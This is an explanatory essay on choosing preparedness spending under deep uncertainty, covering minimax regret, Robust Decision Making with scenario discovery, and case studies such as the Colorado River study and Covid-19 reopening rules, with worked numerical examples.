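R(a, s) = L(a, s) − min over b of L(b, s)

*Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the worked example, an option's regret in each column is its loss minus the lowest loss in that column. The lowest losses are 0 when no hazard comes, 110 for the named hazard and 606 for the unlisted one.

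| Option | No hazard | Named hazard | Unlisted hazard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 890 | 394 | 890 |
| Specific bet | 10 | 0 | 404 | 404 |
| Generic programme | 6 | 396 | 0 | 396 |
| Half on each | 8 | 198 | 202 | 202 |

The generic programme's largest regret is the lowest of the three pure options, but by just 8. The example favours generic spending only because of the 4 in peacetime benefits from cleaner air. Without them, the generic programme and the specific bet would each have a largest regret of 400, and their equal-weight averages would also tie.

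The half-and-half mixture has about half the largest regret of either pure option, although it is never the best option in any future.

The subtraction fixes one of maximin's faults. Suppose the named hazard would do an extra 600 of damage that no programme could prevent. The specific bet's worst loss stays at 1,010, but the generic programme's rises to 1,106. A maximin funder would therefore switch to the specific bet, or put 62.5 per cent into it if mixtures were allowed, even though both programmes achieve the same as before. The regrets don't change, because the extra 600 is added to every option's loss under that hazard and cancels.

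Regret here means a difference in outcomes, not a feeling. Manski describes the largest regret as a measure of how far lack of knowledge can push a decision from the best available one. He prefers minimax regret because a small largest regret means that the decision is nearly optimal in every future considered. According to the TU Delft slides, the rule also suits elected officials, who may have to justify their choices afterwards. Users of Robust Decision Making calculate regret as one measure among several. Regret also bears on how much a funder should pay to find out which future is coming.

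### Why minimax regret splits the budget

To find the best mixture, let x be the share of the budget that goes to the specific bet. The regret is then 396(1 − x) if the named hazard comes and 404x if an unlisted one does. Raising x lowers one and raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

396(1 − x) = 404x, which gives x = 396/800 = 0.495

The funder puts 50.5 per cent into the generic programme and 49.5 per cent into the specific bet, and the largest regret falls to about 200. Hazards with a match between 0 and 1 do not change this result, since they cause less regret than the two extremes. At a match of 0.505 every mixture does equally well.

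Manski derived the general formula for a planner dividing a population between two treatments, A and B. In Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, the share given to B is

M(B) / [M(A) + M(B)]

where M(B) is the largest advantage that B has over A in any future and M(A) is the largest advantage that A has over B. If B is the generic programme, its largest advantage is 1,010 − 606 = 404, and that of the specific bet is 506 − 110 = 396, so the formula gives 404/800, the same 50.5 per cent. Manski's explanation is that putting everyone on one treatment removes all chance of one error and exposes everyone to the opposite error. A split makes some of each error and avoids the largest version of both.

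This reason for diversifying differs from the usual one in finance, where an investor with known probabilities diversifies out of aversion to risk. Manski's planner has no probabilities and need not be averse to risk, yet still splits between two treatments whenever either might be the better one. A planner who minimises expected loss would instead move the entire budget from one programme to the other as the named hazard's share of arrivals passed 50.5 per cent. If experts disagree about whether that share is 45 or 55 per cent, such a sudden switch is hard to defend, and splitting looks more sensible.

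The result depends on the proportional assumption. Suppose a vaccine needs the full $10 billion and half the money buys nothing useful. The half-and-half mixture then loses 758 against the named hazard, because only the half-sized generic programme does any good, and its regret there is 648, far worse than either pure option. Manski shows that minimax regret still leads to a split if the planner values each additional gain less than the one before. But his planner can always give half the people a treatment that works fully for them, while a funder who spends half as much on a vaccine may not get half the benefit.

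Manski reports that his proposal is controversial in medicine because it gives similar patients different treatments, though nobody objects when an investor holds several assets. A preparedness budget is closer to the investor's case. Manski also points out that varying treatments lets a planner learn which one works and adjust the shares over time. This benefit is smaller for pandemic preparedness because the most important test comes only when a hazard arrives.

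Funders who have rough probabilities can still use them. Manski describes intermediate rules for a planner who can state only upper and lower limits on the probabilities. Suppose informed people agree that the named hazard will supply between 5 and 60 per cent of arrivals, and a funder puts a fraction x of the budget into the specific bet and the rest into the generic programme. For each share of arrivals in that range, an analyst can compare the expected loss from this mixture, if a hazard comes, with the expected loss from the best option at that share. At 5 per cent the generic programme is best, and the mixture's shortfall is 364x. At 60 per cent the specific bet is best, and the shortfall is 76(1 − x). The largest shortfall is smallest when x is about 0.17, so the funder puts 83 per cent into the generic programme. Even very loose limits on the probabilities can thus move a third of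 the budget.

### Regret when there is some evidence

The table applies when the funder learns nothing before choosing. When there is evidence, the analyst evaluates a decision rule, which is a plan for what to do after each possible result. The rule's regret in any given future is the chance that it leads to the wrong choice, multiplied by the harm of that choice.

Manski illustrates this with an early Covid-19 trial in China of the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir. Within 28 days, 19 of the 99 patients who received the drugs died, against 25 of the 100 who received standard care. The researchers reported no benefit because the difference was not statistically significant. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov compared the usual significance test with the rule of choosing whichever treatment did better in the trial, and found that the largest regret was much lower under the second rule. A significance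 test puts the burden of proof on the new drug, whereas regret includes the loss from wrongly rejecting a drug as well as the loss from wrongly adopting one.

A larger trial would reduce the error in that comparison, but in preparedness most of the doubt would remain, because the trial tests one disease and the funder cares about another. Economists use the term *partial identification* for cases where even unlimited data of the available kind would leave a range of possible answers.

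Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, give a simple case. A policy-maker wants to know the benefit of a new policy over the status quo. A study estimates this benefit with standard error σ, but the true benefit for the target population may differ by up to k from the one the study measures. If k is no more than about 1.25σ, the minimax-regret rule is to adopt the policy whenever the estimate is positive, just as it would be if k were zero.

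When k is larger, the policy-maker should sometimes adopt the policy only in part, or adopt it with some probability. With a standard error of 10 and a possible gap of 20, the formula of Qiu and Stoye gives full adoption for estimates above about 18.8 and no adoption for estimates below about −18.8. Between those limits the share rises linearly, so an estimate of 9.4 gives a share of 75 per cent. Qiu and Stoye call this feature "maybe controversial" and point to Manski for a defence of it. Partial adoption seems fairly natural for a preparedness budget, since a 75 per cent share can mean spending three-quarters of the money, provided that returns are proportional.

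Montiel Olea and colleagues found that when the gap is large relative to the sampling error, infinitely many decision rules tie for the smallest maximum regret, and all of them randomise or split for some results. Two funders could therefore both follow minimax regret, read the same study and still divide their money differently. They also found that the policy-maker cannot narrow the choice by discarding dominated rules, because in these problems no rule does at least as well as another in every state and better in some. They suggest using the rule that randomises least often, because policy-makers may dislike exposing only part of a population to a policy. That reason is weaker for budgets, which people routinely divide.

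### More than one named hazard

Now suppose the funder could also bet on a second named hazard, which is equally severe and has its own vaccine. Neither vaccine works against the other hazard. The generic programme works equally well against both hazards.

If a funder now puts everything into one vaccine and the other named hazard arrives, the loss is 1,010 when it could have been 110, a regret of 900. Splitting the money evenly between the vaccines prevents 45 per cent of the damage from either hazard, for a loss of 560 and a regret of 450. The generic programme still has a regret of 396, so it is the minimax regret choice. Adding some of each vaccine doesn't help this time. If the funder puts a share g into the generic programme and divides the rest evenly between the vaccines, the regret from either named hazard is 450 − 54g, which is lowest when g is 1.

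Adding the second named hazard therefore raises the generic share of the budget from about half to all of it. Manski notes that with more than two treatments the minimax-regret choice is not always a split, and cites an example by Jörg Stoye in which everyone receives a single treatment. The two-vaccine table is another such case.

The general rule for n named hazards is easy to derive if programme costs are ignored. Let each hazard do damage D. A specific bet with the whole budget behind it prevents a fraction s of the damage from its own hazard, and the generic programme prevents a fraction g of the damage from any of them. An even spread over n bets prevents s/n of the damage from whichever hazard comes. The best choice in hindsight would have prevented s, so the regrets are

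even spread: D × (s − s/n)

generic programme: D × (s − g)

The generic programme does better than an even spread when g is greater than s/n. In the example, s is 90 per cent and g is 50 per cent for named hazards, so the generic programme does better with as few as two bets (90/2 = 45). With four named hazards, such as Lassa fever, Nipah, Rift Valley fever and MERS, it would need to prevent only a little over 22.5 per cent of the damage. Any unlisted hazard strengthens the case for the generic programme, because the even spread does nothing against that hazard.

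An even spread that fails this test is worse than the generic programme in every future, so the funder can reject it without calculating regret. Regret matters for the remaining alternative, spending everything on one named hazard. The generic programme prevents more damage from other named hazards than from unlisted ones, so the share of arrivals that the chosen hazard must supply for this option to minimise expected loss can rise from 50.5 to as much as 56 per cent. A funder who believed that Lassa fever would supply more than 56 per cent would minimise expected loss by putting everything into a Lassa vaccine, however many other diseases were on the list. Minimax regret excludes that choice because it gives no hazard more weight than another of the same severity.

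The rule also assumes that the bets compete for the same money and that each bet's results are proportional to the money spent on it. If each vaccine needed only a tenth of the budget to prevent 90 per cent of the damage from its hazard, a funder could buy ten and have that protection against ten hazards. The quantity to compare with g is what a bet achieves with 1/n of the budget. This might be much more than s/n for cheap vaccines, or nothing for expensive ones.

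### An option nobody picks can change the ranking

The main objection to minimax regret is that the ranking of two options can depend on a third. For example, a larger version of the specific bet could be added to the table with one named hazard. It costs 50 and prevents 99 per cent of the damage at full match, so it loses 50 if no hazard comes, 60 against the named hazard and 1,050 against an unlisted one. The lowest loss in the named-hazard column falls from 110 to 60, so the regret of every existing option in that column rises by 50.

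| Option | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|
| Specific bet | 404 | 404 |
| Larger specific bet | not available | 444 |
| Generic programme | 396 | 446 |
| Do nothing | 890 | 940 |

The specific bet now ranks above the generic programme, although neither has changed and the funder does not choose the larger bet. Someone who wanted the original vaccine could get this result by proposing a larger bet that nobody intended to fund.

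The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. He considered it a serious fault that minimax regret can violate *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the condition that adding an option should not change the order of the others. Milnor had included the same condition among his axioms. Some modern theorists, including the economist Ken Binmore, agree with Chernoff.

Manski replies that consistency across different menus is not valuable in itself. A planner faces one menu and wants a good result from it, so the violation matters only if it leads to a bad choice. He observes that a unique minimax-regret choice is never dominated, and that when several options tie, at least one of them is generally undominated. He also cites Amartya Sen, who argued that one cannot judge such conditions without knowing the context of the decision.

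Manski's reply is correct but incomplete, because both options here are undominated and an undominated option can still be a poor one. A better answer is that regret, by definition, compares an option only with others the funder could have chosen. A funder with $10 billion cannot buy a $50 billion vaccine, so the vaccine should be left out of the comparison. If a partner offers the extra money, it should be included, and the generic programme really would fall further short of what was possible. Analysts can therefore guard against manipulation by checking strictly which options are feasible and repeating the calculation without any whose feasibility is disputed.

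Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses violations of the independence condition as the behavioural sign that a decision-maker perceives ambiguity, the economists' term for not having probabilities. A funder with definite probabilities would compare expected losses, and adding a third option could not change the result. But a decision-maker can lack probabilities and still satisfy the condition. Maximin uses no probabilities, and adding a larger bet to the list does not change how it ranks the others.

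The irrelevant option has less effect if the funder can divide the $10 billion between the generic programme and the original bet, while the larger bet remains all-or-nothing. If x is the share given to the original bet, the regrets are equal when 446 − 396x = 404x, and the largest regret is 225. Adding the larger bet then raises x from 49.5 to about 56 per cent, a shift of about $600 million, rather than reversing the whole decision as it did before.

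Every other simple rule faces similar objections. Earl Nordbrock listed eight properties that a good rule for statistical decisions should have, and noted that none of the common rules had all of them. *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (Nordbrock, 1974) proposes a repeated version of minimax regret that has all eight, but only for problems that meet certain conditions. Chernoff found that no rule met every requirement on his own list, and that after he dropped one requirement, the only rule left was to give every state of the world equal weight. That rule ignores irrelevant options, but its answer can change when somebody splits one column of the table into two.

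### How the division of hazards drives the answer

Listing the same future twice does not affect minimax regret, but dividing a hazard into parts with separate countermeasures does. Under the rule for n hazards, any generic programme that does some good will beat an even spread if the analyst divides the hazards finely enough. For example, an analyst who treats "coronaviruses" as one hazard with one vaccine recommends 50.5 per cent for the generic programme, but would recommend 100 per cent after listing two coronaviruses with separate vaccines.

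We can measure the match instead of choosing whether to count one hazard or two. Let c be the match between each vaccine and the hazard the other vaccine targets. At c = 1 the two hazards are effectively one, and at c = 0 they are unrelated.

| Match with the other hazard (c) | Generic share that minimises the largest regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 396 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 396 |
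| 0.2 | 10% | 364 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 278 |
| 1 | 50.5% | 200 |

The drop between 0.1 and 0.2 is sudden because the generic programme beats an even pair of vaccines in every future when c is below 0.12. Above that value the pair does better against both named hazards, and the funder keeps the generic programme only as protection against unlisted ones. Unlike the odds that each virus will appear, a vaccine's protection against a related virus can be tested in a laboratory, but few such tests could distinguish 10 per cent from 20.

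Which hazards the analyst lists matters as much as how finely the analyst divides them. Suppose the second coronavirus is replaced by a foodborne hazard, against which clean air and masks do nothing, and a $10 billion food-safety programme would prevent 90 per cent of the damage. The generic programme then has a regret of 896 if the foodborne hazard comes. The minimax-regret choice is to put half the money into the vaccine and half into food safety, for a largest regret of 450. The generic programme gets nothing, because moving any money to it would increase the largest regret.

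If the analyst never thinks of foodborne hazards, the analysis leaves out this regret. Manski notes that decision theory treats any state missing from the list as impossible. The column for an unlisted hazard with a match of 0 only partly corrects for this, because it still assumes that the generic programme works against whatever hazard arrives. Before relying on a minimax-regret result, an analyst should therefore look for hazards that the generic programme would miss but another affordable programme would stop.

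The analyst should also report the largest regret for several splits, because the recommended share can change much more than the regret does. At c = 0.1, the best choice is to put everything into the generic programme, which gives a largest regret of 396. A funder who put 10 per cent into it and divided the rest between the two vaccines would have a largest regret of 404.

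## Testing plans against many futures with Robust Decision Making

With maximin, minimax regret and the other simple rules, an analyst chooses a plan from a finished loss table, so the choice depends on the few futures and figures in that table. In *Robust Decision Making* (RDM), which researchers at RAND developed around 2000, the analyst builds a computer model of the problem, runs each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, and looks for the conditions under which it fails. Decision makers then use those conditions to improve the plans or choose between them.

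The approach grew out of an argument at RAND about computer models of combat. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982, sceptics challenged RAND's modellers to predict the war during the weeks the British fleet needed to reach the islands. The modellers declined, saying their models were meant to give insight. The sceptics asked what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the models' predictions. The developers of RDM later answered that a model can show which assumptions a plan depends on, even if it cannot predict the future.

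### From framing the decision to weighing the trade-offs

The usual analysis starts with a forecast and looks for the best plan. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes RDM as running this "backward", starting with a plan and looking for the futures in which it would fail. One of its examples is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. The agency's 25-year plan from 2005 relied on raising groundwater use by 75 per cent and recycled water use by 600 per cent. It did not account for climate change, and in 2007 RAND helped the agency test the plan.

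The first step is to frame the decision by listing four elements, which RDM users call XLRM. The uncertainties (X) are factors outside the decision-makers' control, and the levers (L) are the actions they can take. The relationships (R), usually a computer model, link the uncertainties and levers to the measures (M), which are the outcomes people care about. The agency's uncertainties included the future climate, the price of imported water and its own ability to meet its recycling targets. Its levers were investments in supply and efficiency, and its main measure was the combined cost of the plan and any water shortages.

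Next, the analyst tests the plan against many futures. RAND used 200, each with a different combination of assumptions. The agency counted a future as a failure if the total cost was at least 20 per cent higher than it had expected. The 2005 plan failed in about 120 of the 200.

The third step is to find what the failures have in common. Three of the model's six uncertain factors mattered, and only in combination: precipitation fell by at least 10 per cent, the amount of it soaking into the region's aquifers fell by at least 3 per cent, and climate change affected imports more than the agency expected. The plan did reasonably well unless all three happened.

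RAND then tested revised versions of the plan in which the agency compared projected supply with demand every five years and took further action if the gap grew too wide. Adding this review to the 2005 plan, with no change to the early investments, cut the failures from about 120 to about 30.

The last step is to weigh the trade-offs among the revised plans. Making every proposed improvement at once would have removed almost all the failures, but that plan was the hardest to carry out. The agency chose an intermediate plan with regular reviews, more recycling and more storage of surplus water from wet years. This plan failed in 25 futures. RAND had no good cost figures for the improvements and ranked them by difficulty instead, so the agency's choice rested partly on judgement. In the model, the agency always carries out its five-yearly review and acts on the result, whereas a real agency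 might skip the review or ignore its result.

Analysts can repeat these steps as often as necessary. A revised plan has weaknesses of its own, which they find by testing it again, often in a wider set of futures.

### How scenario discovery works

When there are thousands of runs and a dozen or more uncertain factors, it is hard to see by eye what the failures have in common. RDM users therefore use an algorithm, in a process they call *scenario discovery*. The algorithm takes a table with one row for each run, listing the values of the uncertain factors and whether the plan passed or failed. It searches for ranges of a few factors that enclose most of the failures and few of the passes. Analysts call such a set of ranges a box, because ranges on two factors mark out a rectangle on a graph.

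A common choice is the Patient Rule Induction Method, which Friedman and Fisher published in 1999. It begins with a box that contains every run. For each factor, it tries cutting a thin slice, typically about 5 per cent of the runs, from either the top or the bottom of the range. It makes whichever cut leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box, then repeats the process on the smaller box. The method is "patient" because it takes thin slices, so one bad early cut does little harm. The analyst then picks one box from the resulting series.

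Two measures help with that choice:

coverage = failures inside the box / all failures

density = failures inside the box / all runs inside the box

A box with high coverage contains most of the futures in which the plan fails, and one with high density contains few in which it succeeds. Cutting the box down usually raises density but lowers coverage, so the analyst has to trade one for the other. The analyst also prefers a box that restricts few factors, since people can discuss two conditions more easily than seven.

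Lempert and colleagues describe an analysis of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the US government compensates insurers after very large attacks. In 2007, Congress was debating whether to renew the act. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors over thousands of runs to see when the act would save taxpayers money. Two factors did most to distinguish the runs in which it saved money from those in which it did not: the chance of an attack costing more than $40 billion, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to pay. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that the act would cost taxpayers money, but both had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners. Almost any other assumption reversed the conclusion. Congress renewed the act, and RAND's researchers believe their analysis contributed significantly to the debate.

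### The worked example by hand

The worked example is small enough to do without a computer. The generic programme's protection, 40 per cent of the damage plus 10 per cent times the match, was a guess, so the guess should become one of the uncertainties. Let d be the fraction of the planned protection that the programme delivers. If a hazard comes, its loss in billions of dollars is

1,006 − d × (400 + 100m)

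Suppose the funder counts any loss above 700 as a failure. The specific bet loses 1,010 − 900m, so it fails when the match m is below 0.34. The generic programme loses at most 606 if it delivers its full planned protection, so it never fails in that case. It fails if d, the share of planned protection it delivers, is below 306 / (400 + 100m), which is 77 per cent at no match and 61 per cent at full match.

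Scenario discovery would find this in, for example, a set of 100 futures in which a hazard comes. The set combines ten values of the match (0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95) with ten values of delivery, d (52.5 per cent, 57.5 per cent and so on up to 97.5 per cent). The generic programme fails in 36 of these futures. The first cut could remove the ten futures with the highest delivery, none of which are failures, and raise the density of failures from 36 to 40 per cent. Removing the ten with the highest match would raise it only to about 38 per cent, and cutting the lowest values of either would reduce it. The algorithm therefore cuts high delivery first, and does so again in each of the next six rounds.

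| Box for the generic programme | Futures inside | Failures inside | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 100 | 36 | 36% | 100% |
| Delivery below 75% | 50 | 36 | 72% | 100% |
| Delivery below 70% | 40 | 34 | 85% | 94% |
| Delivery below 65% | 30 | 29 | 97% | 81% |
| Delivery below 70% and match below 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 56% |

Most analysts would probably choose "delivery below 70 per cent". It needs one condition, misses two failures and includes six futures in which the programme passes. The last row has perfect density, but it needs a second condition and leaves out almost half the failures.

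The specific bet, the vaccine, fails in 30 of the 100 futures, all those with a match below 0.3. That is six fewer failures than the generic programme has, so a funder who only counted failures would buy the vaccine. The comparison slightly favours the vaccine, because it always delivers its full protection in these futures and a real vaccine might not. At full match, however, the vaccine could lose almost two-thirds of its planned effect before its loss passed 700.

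Mixtures can pass too. If the vaccine does not match at all and the generic programme delivers in full, a mixture passes only if at least 77 per cent of the money goes to the generic programme. With 80 per cent in the generic programme and 20 per cent in the vaccine, the generic programme must deliver 96 per cent of its planned protection if there is no match, but only 32 per cent if there is a full match. This mixture fails in 28 of the 100 futures, slightly fewer than either option alone.

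An analyst using RDM would try to improve these plans as well as choose among them. The generic programme's weakness is poor delivery, so the analyst would look for ways to improve delivery. Suppose the funder spent 5 per cent of the budget on regular exercises, in which hospitals and factories practise using the equipment, and the rest on the programme itself. The revised plan would pass in every future as long as the exercises kept delivery above 81 per cent. Whether exercises can do that is a new uncertainty for the next round of tests, but a funder could investigate it before any hazard arrives, which is not possible for the match.

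### How the failure threshold drives the result

The funder chose 700 as the limit, and the recommendation depends on it. The table below assumes that both programmes deliver in full.

| Losses above this count as failure | Specific bet passes if the match is at least | Generic programme passes if the match is at least | Smallest generic share that passes at every match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.57 | never passes | none |
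| 600 | 0.46 | 0.06 | none |
| 700 | 0.34 | any match | 77% |
| 800 | 0.23 | any match | 52% |
| 900 | 0.12 | any match | 27% |

With a loss limit of 700, the generic programme looks very safe. With a limit of 500, it fails in every future where a hazard comes, because it loses 506 even against the named hazard. The specific bet is the only pure option that ever passes in those futures. A funder with a strict limit therefore bets on the vaccine, while one with a looser limit buys generic protection. The same reversal occurs at a limit of 700 if the hazard is twice as damaging. The generic programme then loses at least 1,006, and the specific bet passes when the match is above 0.73.

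A pass-or-fail measure also does not show how badly a plan fails. In the 100 futures, the worst loss is 965 for the specific bet and 793 for the generic programme, yet each counts as one failure, as does a loss of 701.

The water agency could base its threshold on its own budget, but a preparedness funder has no such obvious figure. It might use the point at which hospitals run out of beds or a government can no longer borrow. If nobody can defend a particular threshold, the analyst should report the results for several. In this example, the generic programme passes against every hazard if the threshold is 606 or more, and against none if it is below 506.

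### The Colorado River study

One of the most extensive uses of RDM in public planning was a study of the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres. In 2010 the seven states that share the river and the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages it with them, began to study whether it could meet demand until 2060. The Bureau had RAND test RDM on the problem, then used the method for the main study, which it published in 2012.

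The analysts combined 1,959 river flow sequences with six water demand scenarios and two reservoir operation scenarios, which gave 23,508 futures. Some of the flow sequences came from historical and prehistoric climate records and others from climate models. The Bureau's planning model then simulated the dams and reservoirs month by month in each future. The two most important tests were whether the upper states passed at least 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year downstream on a ten-year average (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres), and whether the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, stayed above an elevation of 1,000 feet.

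Under existing management, the river failed both tests in many futures. Scenario discovery linked the danger at Lake Mead to two conditions: a long-term average flow below 15 million acre-feet a year, and an eight-year drought with an average flow below 13 million. Similar conditions had occurred in the historical record, so even a state official who distrusted climate models had reason to worry about them. The upper states' failures came from a decline in flow that appeared only in climate projections.

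The states and other interested parties then assembled four portfolios of measures such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. One aimed at reliable supply and another at environmental performance. An all-inclusive portfolio contained every measure in either of those, and a minimal one contained only the measures in both. In each simulated future, the model added the next measure on the portfolio's list when reservoir levels or recent flows fell below set limits.

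In the futures with declining supply, the reliability portfolio and the all-inclusive one protected Lake Mead best and cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental portfolio cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion and protected the lake less well. None of the four portfolios passed in every future. Some versions still built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest, partly because a few years of flow are a poor predictor of flow in later decades. In a 2015 follow-up, Bloom estimated that once the chance of a severe decline in supply reached about 30 per cent, the measures on the list would probably not be enough. The states would then need to consider larger changes, such as water markets and new pricing.

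The states then developed the measures with the least regret across the portfolios. Similarly, when CEPI chose vaccine platforms, the same four projects kept appearing in the best portfolios. People can often agree more easily on a core of measures than on a whole plan. The Water Utility Climate Alliance, a group of ten large US utilities, now recommends such methods for long-term planning.

A preparedness funder would be in a weaker position than the Bureau, which already had a detailed model of its dams and reservoirs and was mostly uncertain about future inflows and demand for water. For an unlisted hazard, the effect of spending on harm is about as uncertain as the hazard itself, and running a model 23,508 times doesn't correct for doubtful assumptions about that effect.

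### Pandemics and AI governance

The main trial of RDM in a pandemic came during Covid-19. Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues (2021), in *Reopening California*, tested 78 rules for tightening and relaxing restrictions while vaccination was under way. Each rule set restrictions on a scale from 1 (none) to 6 (everyone but essential workers stays at home), according to how common infection was:

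restriction level = 1 + the smaller of 5 and (caution × infections per thousand people)

With a caution of 6 and one person in 2,000 infected, for example, the restriction level is 4. Restrictions end when vaccination reaches a set threshold. California's actual rule corresponded to a caution of about 5. Some of the 78 rules kept caution constant, some lowered it on a fixed date and others lowered it as vaccination spread. The uncertainties included new variants, the public's willingness to accept vaccines and how people would behave after vaccination.

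A constant caution level of 6, the baseline, had a regret of 12 deaths per 100,000 people and 238 days of restrictions on the study's summary measures. A rule that started at 24 and dropped to a tenth of that in late September 2021 had a regret of 5 deaths per 100,000 and 225 days. The second rule did better on both measures, so anyone who cared only about deaths and days of restrictions would have had no reason to prefer the baseline. This finding was more useful than a ranking because it did not require anyone to decide how many days of restrictions a life was worth.

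Nascimento de Lima and colleagues knew of no other use of such methods to inform Covid-19 policy. RAND's *Reopening Under Uncertainty* describes the same work more briefly, and *Robust Decision Making in Health Policy* (2022), a doctoral dissertation, includes it as one of its papers, so the three publications are one test. That test concerned the response to a virus that was already spreading, with ten months of data on deaths in California to calibrate the model. A funder choosing between vaccines and clean air before a hazard appears would have no comparable data.

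For planning ahead of a pandemic, there is so far only a proposal. Hadjisotiriou, Marchau and colleagues (2023), in *Decision making under deep uncertainty for pandemic policy planning*, recommend that governments replace "predict and act" with "prepare, monitor, and adapt". A government would start with a basic policy, work out how it might fail, and decide in advance what to watch for and how to respond. They acknowledge that there is "no hard evidence" yet that this will work for pandemics, but they support it by comparing South Korea, which monitored events closely and had contingency plans, with the United States, which they say relied mainly on forecasts. By March 2023 South Korea had recorded 665 COVID-19 deaths per million people and the United States 3,437. However, the two countries differed in many other ways, and South Korea's success is at most indirect evidence for a formal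 method.

Proposals to apply Robust Decision Making to AI governance are at an even earlier stage. Their advocates would model AI developers, regulators and the public as separate agents who respond to one another. The uncertainties would include the speed of AI progress, the computing power that very capable systems need and the number of secret projects. A search algorithm would look for combinations of policies, such as licences, audits and controls on the supply of chips, that did well across tens of thousands of futures. A more recent proposal is for open-source software, or a consultancy, to help policy institutes test their strategies in this way. Its author knew of nobody doing this in 2026.

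The problem of uncertain relationships is most severe for these proposals. There is no record of how governments and companies behave during a very rapid advance in AI, so the modeller would have to invent many of the agents' rules and could not check them against the past. Such a model might still be worth building to find out which assumptions matter most, but the percentage of futures in which a policy passes would not measure how safe the policy is.

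### Whether counting futures brings back probabilities

The same mistake is possible wherever analysts use RDM. In the worked example, the generic programme failed in 36 of 100 futures and the specific bet in 30. Those futures allowed delivery to fall to about 50 per cent. If the analyst had considered delivery below 60 per cent implausible, 20 futures would have dropped out. The generic programme would then have failed in 16 of the remaining 80, and the specific bet in 24. Changing the range of one factor reverses the ranking. Counting futures gives each the same weight, and equal weights behave just like probabilities.

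In *Tough enough?* (2020), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examine *robust satisficing*, the norm that many users of RDM recommend, which is to choose the plan that does acceptably well across the widest range of futures. The case for it begins with the reasonable worry that a plan that is best under one set of probabilities may be disastrous under another that fits the evidence equally well. Some other rules for decision-makers with many possible sets of probabilities judge a plan only by its worst expected result, or by its worst and best. Mogensen and Thorstad object that these rules ignore everything in between. If two tax policies do about equally well at the extremes, the one that also does well in moderate conditions seems better.

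Saying that a plan does well in *more* cases, however, requires a way to measure how many cases there are. Martin Starr's domain criterion, a rule published in 1966 that partly inspired RDM, does this explicitly. It treats all possible sets of probabilities as equally likely and picks the plan that performs best under the largest number of them. But people who cannot assign probabilities to events seem no better able to assign probabilities to sets of probabilities.

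An older argument from Leonard Savage sharpens the difficulty. Suppose a funder cannot decide whether the named hazard will supply 20 or 60 per cent of arrivals, and gives the two estimates equal weight. The funder has in effect settled on 40 per cent, which could have gone into an ordinary expected-value calculation.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a defence of RDM. If the evidence is too thin for any single set of probabilities to be right, the sets are not rival candidates for the truth, so a measure of how many there are is not a probability that one of them is correct. They are not sure how convincing this is. RDM's own literature often calls the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct set exists. The defence also doesn't apply to the more common kind of RDM analysis, which counts futures, because exactly one future will happen. Counting the 36 failures in the worked example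 is an analysis of this kind, and it is the same as applying the equal-weights rule after replacing every loss with a pass or a fail.

The objection shows that analysts shouldn't use the count to choose a plan, but much of RDM is unaffected. The specific bet fails when the match is below 0.34, however many futures the analyst runs and whatever range they cover, because that boundary comes from the model and the threshold. Coverage, density and the failure count depend on how the analyst chose the futures, so a report that gives them should also give the ranges the analyst used.

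### Settling for an acceptable result

Robust satisficing also needs a defence of accepting a result that is merely good enough. RDM's developers cite Herbert Simon, who described satisficing as stopping a search once an option is acceptable, to avoid the effort of looking further. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that this does not fit RDM, which compares plans whose results are already available. Taken literally, robust satisficing would even let a funder choose a plan that another plan beats in every future. They suggest treating it as a minimum requirement, so that the funder can still reject such plans.

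They find a better defence in the theory of voting, treating each plausible set of probabilities as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each votes for its favourite plan. Suppose 60 per cent favour a generic programme and 40 per cent a vaccine. If someone divides the generic programme into two nearly identical versions, one with slightly more masks and one with slightly more clean air, the 60 per cent may split evenly between them, and the vaccine wins with 40 per cent. Robust satisficing lets each voter approve every plan it finds acceptable. Most of those who approve one version will approve the other, so dividing the programme does not hurt its chances.

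This defence works only if "acceptable" means a fixed standard, such as a loss of no more than 700. RDM analysts often use a limit on regret instead, and then adding an option can change which plans pass. In the earlier table, the generic programme had a regret of 396 against the named hazard, so it would pass a limit of 400. Adding the larger vaccine bet raised that regret to 446, so the programme would fail. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer fixed standards, especially for catastrophes. If nothing could stop the planet from becoming uninhabitable, every option would have a regret of zero despite the catastrophe.

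Fixed standards have a drawback that Mogensen and Thorstad do not discuss. Suppose again that the named hazard does an extra 600 of damage that no programme can prevent. At full match, the specific bet then loses 710 and doing nothing loses 1,600. Both fail the standard, although the specific bet has done almost everything that could be done. An analyst who uses a fixed standard should check for futures in which every option fails, and compare the options there by some other measure. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that voting theory may not favour satisficing in the end, since some voting methods need no standard of acceptability.

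### Lempert's defence of the method

Robert Lempert, one of RDM's main developers, and his colleagues wrote in 2006 that RDM is meant to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision-makers to consider, and that it "does not determine the best strategy". They accept that analysts should look for the best plan when risks are well defined. They also allow probabilities into the analysis, but in a narrower form and at the end, when analysts know the conditions under which a plan fails. Analysts can then ask how likely those conditions would have to be for another plan to be better.

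In the worked example, with a limit of 700, the choice between the two pure options depends on whether a match below 0.34 is more likely than serious under-delivery by the generic programme. A funder who thinks a match below 0.34 has at least an even chance, and serious under-delivery at most a one-in-four chance, can choose the generic programme without more precise estimates.

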